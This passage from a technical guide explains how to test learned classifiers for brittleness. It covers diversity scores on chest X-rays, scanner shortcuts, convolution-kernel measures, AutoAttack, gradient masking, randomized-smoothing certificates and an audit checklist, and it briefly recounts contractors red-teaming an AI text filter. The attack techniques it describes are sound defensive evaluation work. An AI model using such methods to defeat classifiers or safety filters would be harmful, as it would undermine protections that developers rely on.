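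The post gives several possible reasons. The filter was a small model that did not fit the adversarial examples. Most of these examples were borderline cases, so they included few of the serious failures the filter was meant to prevent. Many contractors also used the same simple tactics repeatedly, and the team updated the filter only once during the final round. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find different weaknesses and so made the training data more diverse. Redwood Research regarded the project as weak evidence about what better-executed adversarial training could achieve.

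### Diversity scores and accuracy on chest X-rays

If diversity helps only in some cases, a developer would like to measure it before training. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* tested whether existing measures can identify the better training set. One of them, the Vendi Score, compares every sample with every other. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of samples $n$, the score is

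$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score works like a count of distinct samples. Four identical pictures have a score of 1, and four completely different ones have a score of 4. Two pairs of identical pictures give two eigenvalues of one half and a score of 2. The score depends heavily on how one measures similarity, for example by comparing pixels or the representations of a pretrained network.

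The experimenters used five versions of a Spanish hospital's X-ray collection to train networks to recognise pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The table gives the Vendi Score based on a pretrained network and the FID, which here measures how much the training pictures differ from the test pictures.

| Training set | Images | With pneumothorax | Vendi Score | FID | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 86,460 | 306 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
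| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 270 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 43,413 | 36 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The set with the highest Vendi Score produced the second-worst classifier. None of the image or metadata measures computed from the training set alone had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the AUC. The correlation was about 0.7 for the FID and 0.8 for a measure of variety in the doctors' written reports. But with only five training sets, about 12% of random orderings would reach 0.7 and 7% would reach 0.8. The report measure also varied so little between the sets that all five values round to 0.52.

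Calculating the FID requires the test pictures, so it measures how well the training data match a known target, not how diverse they are. It helps a developer who has unlabelled pictures from the hospital where the classifier will be used, but not one who must prepare for unknown sources. The sets also differed greatly in the number of diseased patients, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy.

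### How a second scanner created a shortcut

A radiology resident interviewed for the study named the scanner as the main source of diversity in X-rays, because each manufacturer processes pictures differently. Adding a second scanner should therefore make a training set more diverse. At first sight, the results support this, since the AUC rose from 0.652 with only Philips pictures to 0.796 with pictures from both scanners.

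Most of this improvement disappears when each scanner is considered separately. The classifier trained on both had an AUC of 0.636 on Philips pictures and 0.525 on Imaging Dynamics pictures, the latter barely better than guessing. The overall AUC can be higher than both because it also includes comparisons between patients on different scanners. In the training data, 0.63% of Philips pictures showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.08% of the others. A classifier can therefore raise its overall AUC by recognising the scanner and giving every Philips picture a higher score.

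The test set contains 74 diseased patients from the Philips scanner and 3 from the other, while healthy patients are split 49.3% to 50.7%. A classifier that used only the scanner would rank a diseased Philips patient above every healthy patient from the other scanner and tie with the healthy Philips patients. Counting each tie as half, its AUC would be

$$\frac{74}{77}\Big(0.507+\frac{0.493}{2}\Big)+\frac{3}{77}\cdot\frac{0.507}{2}\approx0.73,$$

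without any information about the lungs.

The classifier trained only on Philips pictures did better on the unfamiliar scanner (0.666) than the classifier trained on pictures from that scanner (0.525). The test included only three diseased patients, too few for a reliable comparison, but the experimenters saw the same separation between scanners among thousands of healthy patients.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that adding X-rays from another hospital can make a classifier worse, even when the added X-rays make the training data more similar to the test data. They attribute this to a correlation between hospital and disease, which the classifier can use because each hospital leaves recognisable traces in its X-rays.

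Bayes' rule shows when this happens. For a picture $x$ from source $s$,

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x,s)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x,s)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{ill},s)}{P(x\mid\text{healthy},s)}\times\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid s)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid s)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the picture, and the second is how common the disease is at that source. If the disease is equally common at every source, the second factor is constant, so recognising the source does not by itself lower the training loss. Training then tends to favour signs of disease that work for all sources. If the disease is much more common at one source, recognising the source does lower the training loss, but relying on it fails once the proportions change, for example when a hospital starts sending emergency patients to the other scanner.

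The injury filter's training data had the same weakness. Only 10% of the ordinary story samples contained an injury, compared with 46% of the contractors' first examples and 62% of their later rewrites. Anything typical of the contractors' writing therefore predicted the label "injury". Redwood Research suspected that the filter had learned these signs, which would make it harder for the same contractors to fool but no safer on ordinary stories. Pu and colleagues avoided a similar imbalance by matching each family's AI-written texts with an equal number of human ones.

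Removing samples until the label is equally common at every source can discard a lot of data. A developer would have to drop about 87% of the Imaging Dynamics pictures to match the Philips rate, or about 87% of the diseased Philips patients to match the Imaging Dynamics rate. Compton and colleagues found that balancing improved performance in some cases but not always. Where possible, it is better to collect the missing combination of label and source, such as diseased patients from the second scanner or, for a spam filter, legitimate messages from a source that has so far supplied only spam.

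## How to detect that a learned filter is brittle

Developers who choose their training data carefully still have to check whether the resulting filter is brittle. If they have the filter's weights, they can examine it without running it. If they can only submit inputs, they can alter those inputs and see whether its answers change. Testing on new data can also expose failures that no alteration of the old data would reveal.

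### Measuring convolution kernels

Most convolution kernels in image networks are 3 × 3 arrays of weights. In *CNN Filter DB* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper collected more than 1.4 billion of them from 647 published networks and measured the kernels' quality in two ways. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022), they added a third measure and compared robust networks with ordinary ones.

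*Sparsity* is the share of a layer's kernels that do almost nothing. A kernel $F_i$ counts as sparse if its largest weight is at most a hundredth of the largest weight in the whole layer $W$. For $n$ kernels,

$$S=\frac1n\,\Big|\Big\{i:\ \max|F_i|\le\tfrac{1}{100}\max|W|\Big\}\Big|.$$

*Variance entropy* measures how much the kernels differ in shape. The program writes each kernel as a row of nine numbers, subtracts the average row and finds the principal components, which are the nine independent directions in which the rows vary. If component $i$ accounts for a share $a_i$ of the variance, then

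$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9}a_i\log_{10}a_i.$$

$H$ is 0 if all kernels are scaled versions of one pattern. Its maximum is $\log_{10}9\approx0.954$, when they vary equally in all directions.

*Orthogonality* measures redundancy between output channels. Each of the $c$ output channels has a bank of kernels, one for each input channel. With $w_i$ for the weights of bank $i$, scaled to length 1,

$$O=1-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j|.$$

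This is 1 if all the banks are at right angles to each other, and 0 if they all compute the same thing up to scale.

Untrained kernels are random and have a high variance entropy, so a very high value is a bad sign. To find out where randomness begins, Gavrikov and Keuper filled layers of different sizes with random numbers and fitted a curve to the lowest entropies they obtained:

$$T_H(n)=\frac{1.26}{1+e^{-0.89(\log_2 n-2.30)}}-0.31.$$

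A layer counts as no better than random if $H>T_H(n)$. The threshold rises with the number of kernels $n$, from about 0.72 for 16 kernels to 0.95 for 4,096, because a small random sample varies more unevenly by chance than a large one.

Suppose a layer has 64 input and 64 output channels, and so 4,096 kernels. If 410 of them are sparse, $S$ is 0.10. If the first four components account for 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the variance among the rest, then

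$$H=0.6\times0.222+0.2\times0.699+2\times0.1\times1\approx0.47.$$

This entropy is far below the threshold of 0.95, so the layer is not random. But it is less diverse than the average layer in the collection, which had an entropy of 0.69. If a layer has only two banks and their product $w_1\cdot w_2$ is 0.6, its orthogonality is $O=1-(0.6+0.6)/2=0.4$.

There is no similar threshold for too much sparsity or too little diversity. Average entropy fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, and about a tenth of all layers had a sparsity above 0.5. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore recommend judging each case separately.

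### What kernels can reveal about robustness

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 71 adversarially robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same designs. The robust networks had less sparse, more diverse and more orthogonal kernels. A single component accounted for 67% of the variance in kernel shape in the ordinary networks, while the variance was spread more evenly across components in the robust networks.

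The differences were largest in the deepest layers and in the first one. Many first-layer kernels in robust networks computed a weighted sum of the colour channels at one position. Such a kernel, followed by the step that sets negative values to zero, can act as a threshold that removes small changes to the input. The thresholding step in Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model works similarly.

These are correlations, and kernel quality also depends on things other than robustness. A network that is too large for its task leaves many kernels unused. Adversarial training is a harder task, so it may use more of them. The difference in kernel shape between robust and ordinary networks shrank from 0.55 on CIFAR10 to 0.16 on CIFAR100 and 0.01 on ImageNet, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. Ordinary ImageNet networks had excellent kernels but were not robust. Gavrikov and Keuper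 conclude that good kernels are not enough for robustness, and leave open whether improving them during training would help.

The comparison was also slightly uneven, because some of the robust networks had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked.

Shortcuts are even harder to detect from kernels. In the larger collection, networks trained on very different subjects had similar kernels, and Chowers and Weiss found orderly first-layer kernels in networks trained on random labels. The randomness threshold can also be misleading, because networks that had learned to tell generated pictures from real ones still had nearly random kernels at the end of training.

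The measures apply only to convolutional layers, and the published thresholds only to 3 × 3 kernels. They don't work for a BERT-based spam filter or a commercial app whose weights are secret.

### Sensitivity to deformations and to noise

A tester who can run the filter can measure how much its output changes when an input changes in an irrelevant way. For pictures, one such change is a diffeomorphism, a smooth deformation that stretches and shifts parts of the picture without tearing or folding it. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared a network's sensitivity to such deformations with its sensitivity to random noise:

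$$R_f=\frac{\operatorname{median}\lVert f(\tau x)-f(x)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{median}\lVert f(x+\eta)-f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $\tau x$ is the deformed picture and $\eta$ is random noise. The deformation moves pixels near the centre by about one pixel, and the noise changes the pixel values by the same total amount as a typical deformation. A value of 1 means the network is equally sensitive to both.

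Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1 for every network they tested. Training reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern designs, while in simple fully connected networks it rose. Across 15 designs trained on CIFAR10, the logarithms of $R_f$ and of the test error had a correlation of 0.97, and the error was roughly

$$\text{test error}\approx0.2\sqrt{R_f}.$$

An $R_f$ of 0.01 therefore corresponds to an error of about 2%, and an $R_f$ of 0.1 to about 6%. The measurement used only 500 test pictures per network and needs no labels, so a tester can also apply it to pictures from a new source. But the factor 0.2 comes from CIFAR10 and may not hold elsewhere.

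A network with a low ratio can still be sensitive to small changes such as noise. Networks with a lower test error were *more* sensitive to noise, and every network became more sensitive as its training set grew. Petrini and colleagues suggest that a good classifier needs a steep output near the boundary between classes. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (2022), Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to the training pictures. They attribute part of it to averaging over neighbouring positions, which makes a network insensitive to small shifts. The network sets negative values to zero before it averages, so positive and negative noise no longer cancel, and the noise builds up from layer to layer.

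A tester should therefore report both sensitivities as well as their ratio. These sensitivities measure the response to typical changes, so a network with an excellent $R_f$ may still have a robust accuracy near zero. The same limitation applies to tests with Fourier-filtered pictures and to the selectivity and invariance scores for single units.

The developer of a spam filter could reword a message, separately replace the same number of words at random, and compare how much each edit changes the filter's score. She would have to check herself whether the ratio of the two changes correlates with the filter's errors.

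### How AutoAttack measures robust accuracy

Testers can't try every permitted change to an input, so they estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier and measuring the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so this estimate is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to make this limit tighter. It combines four attacks that need no tuning by the tester:

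- Two attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. They start with large steps and halve the step size when progress slows. They differ in the loss they try to raise.
- A third attack also uses gradients, but looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- The fourth, called Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error.

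AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if the classifier gets it right under all of them. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 classifiers, it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

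### Defences that only hide the gradient

Gradient masking causes many overestimates of robustness. It occurs when the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction, so a gradient attack fails even when adversarial examples are close by.

Rescaling a classifier's scores can make it look more robust to gradient-based attacks than it is. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives the wrong class. If the correct class leads by a score of 5, this probability is $1/(1+e^5)$, or about 0.7%, and the attack has a direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer for any input, but it raises the lead to 500 and lowers the probability to about $10^{-217}$, which ordinary 32-bit precision rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so the attack fails and the classifier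 looks perfectly robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR10 classifier with this problem. The same attack became much more effective when they divided the classifier's scores by a constant.

The problem also arises by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that read marks on ballot papers. Two of them often produced such confident outputs that rounding reduced the gradients to zero, and attacks on them worked only with a modified loss function.

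Other defences hide the gradient by design. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways to do this: using steps with no proper gradient, adding randomness that makes the gradient change from one run to the next, and chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Attackers can get around these effects, for example by averaging the gradient over many runs.

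Even a standard method of adversarial training sometimes masks gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a variant that penalises differences between a network's outputs for the original and the altered picture. They trained networks on CIFAR100 with identical settings and different random seeds. These are the accuracies of two of them:

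| Network | Unaltered pictures | Ten-step gradient attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| With masked gradients | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer who relied on the gradient attack would choose the second network, although it is only half as robust under AutoAttack. Seven of ten networks trained with these settings had the problem. All ten had it when the batch size was halved, and none did when it was doubled.

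The table also shows how to recognise masking. Square Attack has less information than a gradient attack, so it should not do much better. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also checks that robust accuracy falls as the attack takes more steps and approaches zero as the permitted change becomes very large. A classifier that fails any of these checks should be tested with a better attack before anyone trusts its score. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask gradients without the usual signs, so passing such a checklist does not prove that a classifier is free of masking.

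*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness scores as particularly sensitive to how the tester sets up the attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) offers a tool that screens classifiers before the slower attacks are run. Its fast score takes about a thirtieth of the time and ranks roughly nine in ten pairs of classifiers in the same order as AutoAttack. When the tool flagged masked gradients, it was right 92% of the time. However, the evidence for the fast score comes only from convolutional networks. The tool also tests several types of change, and leading classifiers were 23.5 points less robust against the worst type than on average. A single AutoAttack score would not reveal this gap because it covers only one type of change.

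### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, so it doesn't depend on how strong the tested attacks are. Randomised smoothing is the certification method that works for the largest networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a precise guarantee for it. The program makes many copies of an input, adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel and classifies each copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common result.

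Suppose the original classifier says "cat" for a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. An adversary who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud of copies. The worst case is a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to this shift. A change of length $r$ then lowers the share of "cat" answers to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used earlier and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The share stays above one half, and the answer stays "cat", for every change shorter than

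$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an adversary could reach this radius by changing one value by 0.64, or 1,000 values by 0.02 each.

The tester can't know $p$ exactly, so she must estimate a safe lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. Even if all copies get the same label, the sample size limits the radius. With a 0.1% risk of error and $\sigma=0.5$, the largest possible radius is about 1.2 for 1,000 copies and about 1.9 for 100,000.

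Larger radii require stronger noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised the first figure to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

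Certification is slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training a network to predict the result instead. *LipNeXt* (2026) also objects that the guarantee is only probabilistic, since some certificates, usually fewer than 0.1%, may be wrong. It favours networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, which give deterministic guarantees.

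A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and covers only changes up to a certain total length. AutoAttack's usual limit on CIFAR10 is 8/255 for each of 3,072 values, which allows a total length of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 leaves most of these changes uncovered. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) had the same mismatch between attack and certificate. Its filter's accuracy under attack was always above the certified figure, by up to 30 points, but this was shown only for the attacks tested. Rotations and changes of wording need separate certificates.

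A certificate also doesn't show that an answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate for every picture but be useless. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, which guarantees that small changes won't correct the mistake. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search for adversarial examples, so developers should not publish them.

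### Held-out sources, worst subgroups and edited pairs

Attacks and certificates start from inputs that the tester already has. Other failures appear only on data with different regularities.

To find shortcuts that work only in some sources, the developer can hold out one hospital, website or collection at a time, as Fomin did with datasets of malicious prompts. Using the held-out source to choose settings will make the result look too good. The method needs several sources, each of which should contain both classes. A source with only spam can be used to measure missed spam but not false alarms. The method also misses any shortcut that works in all the sources. For example, if every collection contains only English messages, holding one out doesn't test the filter on other languages.

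*Subgroup tests* check for failures that average accuracy hides. The tester divides the test inputs by a property such as language, length or type of scam, and reports the accuracy for the worst group. The ordinary hair-colour classifier in Li, Kumar and Pathak's experiments had such a failure. These tests need no retraining, but they need a label for each property and miss failures in groups that nobody thought to define.

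Small groups also produce false alarms. Suppose a filter is 95% accurate on each of 20 groups, and the tester has 50 messages from each. The chance that the filter scores 88% or lower on at least one group is about 54%. She should therefore retest the filter on new messages from the worst group before concluding that it has a weakness there.

*Edited pairs* test whether a filter uses the right part of an input. An editor makes the smallest change that reverses the correct label. For example, "Send us your card number to get your refund" is a scam, while "Never send anyone your card number to get a refund" is good advice. The filter passes only if it labels both correctly. A filter that relies only on "card number" and "refund" gives both messages the same label, so it gets half of the messages right but none of the pairs. The editor can also change something irrelevant, such as a shop's name,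 to check that the filter's label stays the same.

Pairs like these isolate a single cause, which neither held-out sources nor subgroups can do. But editors have to write the pairs, so the pairs cover only the patterns that the editors suspect. If the editors always reverse the label by adding "never", a filter could pass the test by learning that word.

### Disagreement between models trained alike

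Labels are often the most expensive part of a test. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) estimated a network's error without them. They trained two networks with the same design and data but different random seeds, and counted how often their answers differed on new pictures. On CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times this disagreement rate.

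They proved that the two are equal on average if the networks are *calibrated* as a group, meaning that when 80% of them choose a class, that class is correct 80% of the time. Consider all the messages that 80% of such filters call spam. Two randomly chosen filters disagree on

$$0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=32\%$$

of them. A single filter says "spam" with probability 0.8 and is then wrong 20% of the time, or says "benign" with probability 0.2 and is then wrong 80% of the time. Its error is therefore also 32%.

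Calibration can fail on data from new sources. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on one style of image (photographs, artworks, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. Disagreement still approximated the error for most pairs of styles, but not when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

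Disagreement may still be useful for choosing between models. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), it ranked models closely in line with their accuracy on two shifted datasets, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926. The higher correlation came from the dataset with the worse calibration. So a tester may be able to use disagreement to rank several filters even when she can't trust its estimate of any filter's error.

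The method can't detect errors that all the models share. If every copy of a spam filter learns that "free" means spam, they will all misclassify an honest advertisement that uses the word. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested ways to detect such errors in two types of small classifiers called probes. For the first type, a score that needed no labels reached an AUC of 0.773, compared with 0.657 for a detector trained on labelled errors from other datasets and 0.728 when labels from the target data were used. For the second type, the figures were 0.705, 0.641 and 0.824. Labelled errors from other datasets were therefore of little use on new data, and labels from the target data improved on the label-free score only for the second type.

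Differences between random seeds matter for every other test as well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined systems for images, medical scans, text and health records. Copies of a model that differed only in the random seed or a similarly arbitrary choice did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on tests of specific weaknesses. A developer who retrains her filter therefore has to test it again. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds that comparing single copies of two models can make one look better by chance, so a claim that one model is better needs stronger evidence than the usual statistical tests require.

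### Auditing one filter

The procedure below starts with the cheapest steps. Their exact order depends on the filter, since retraining a small filter may cost less than paying people to write test messages.

1. Remove test inputs that nearly duplicate training inputs. Then break down the existing test results by source, class and any other recorded property, and note the worst groups.
2. If the filter is a convolutional network and its weights are available, compute the kernel measures for each layer. A layer above the randomness threshold may point to a fault in training or in loading the weights. Good values are no reason to skip the later steps.
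3. Make random, harmless changes to a few hundred inputs and record how often the answer changes. This needs no labels if the changes clearly preserve the meaning.
4. Train two or three more copies with different seeds and run them on recent, unlabelled inputs. Label the inputs on which they disagree, and also a random sample of those on which they agree, since shared errors appear only there.
5. Retrain the filter without each source in turn, and test it on the source left out.
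6. Have people write edited pairs for the patterns that the earlier steps made suspicious.
7. Attack the filter. For images, run AutoAttack and the checks for masked gradients. For text, let the attacker combine several kinds of edit and adapt them to the filter's answers. If an adversary will be able to study the filter, also pay someone to design an attack for it in particular.
8. Compute certificates if a limit on the total size of a change describes the real threat and the filter can run in its smoothed form.
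9. Draw a random sample from the inputs that the filter receives in use, label it and count the errors.

A serious failure at any step is a reason to repair the filter before starting the next step. After a repair, the developer needs new test inputs, because a filter retrained on its known failures will probably pass the old test.

### What a test without failures can exclude

Suppose the last step finds no errors in $n$ inputs. The filter's error rate need not be zero. If it is $q$, the probability of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-q)^n$. The largest error rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

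$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

With 95% confidence, the error rate is therefore below about $3/n$. Cohen and colleagues use the same formula for noisy copies that all agree.

| Tests without a failure | Error rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% |
| 300,000 | Above 0.001% |

For a filter that processes a million messages a day, 1,000 tests without a failure are still consistent with up to about 3,000 errors daily. A single failure in $n$ tests raises the upper limit on the error rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. The limit applies to each group separately, so 20 tests without a failure in one language rule out only error rates above about 14% for that language.

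The calculation assumes independent draws. If 1,000 test messages are variants of 50 templates, and the filter gets either all or none of the variants of a template right, the set amounts to only 50 independent tests. The limit is then about 6% instead of 0.3%, and it refers to the share of templates the filter gets wrong.

The limit holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. It does not cover next year's scams or messages that a spammer rewrites until the filter lets them through.
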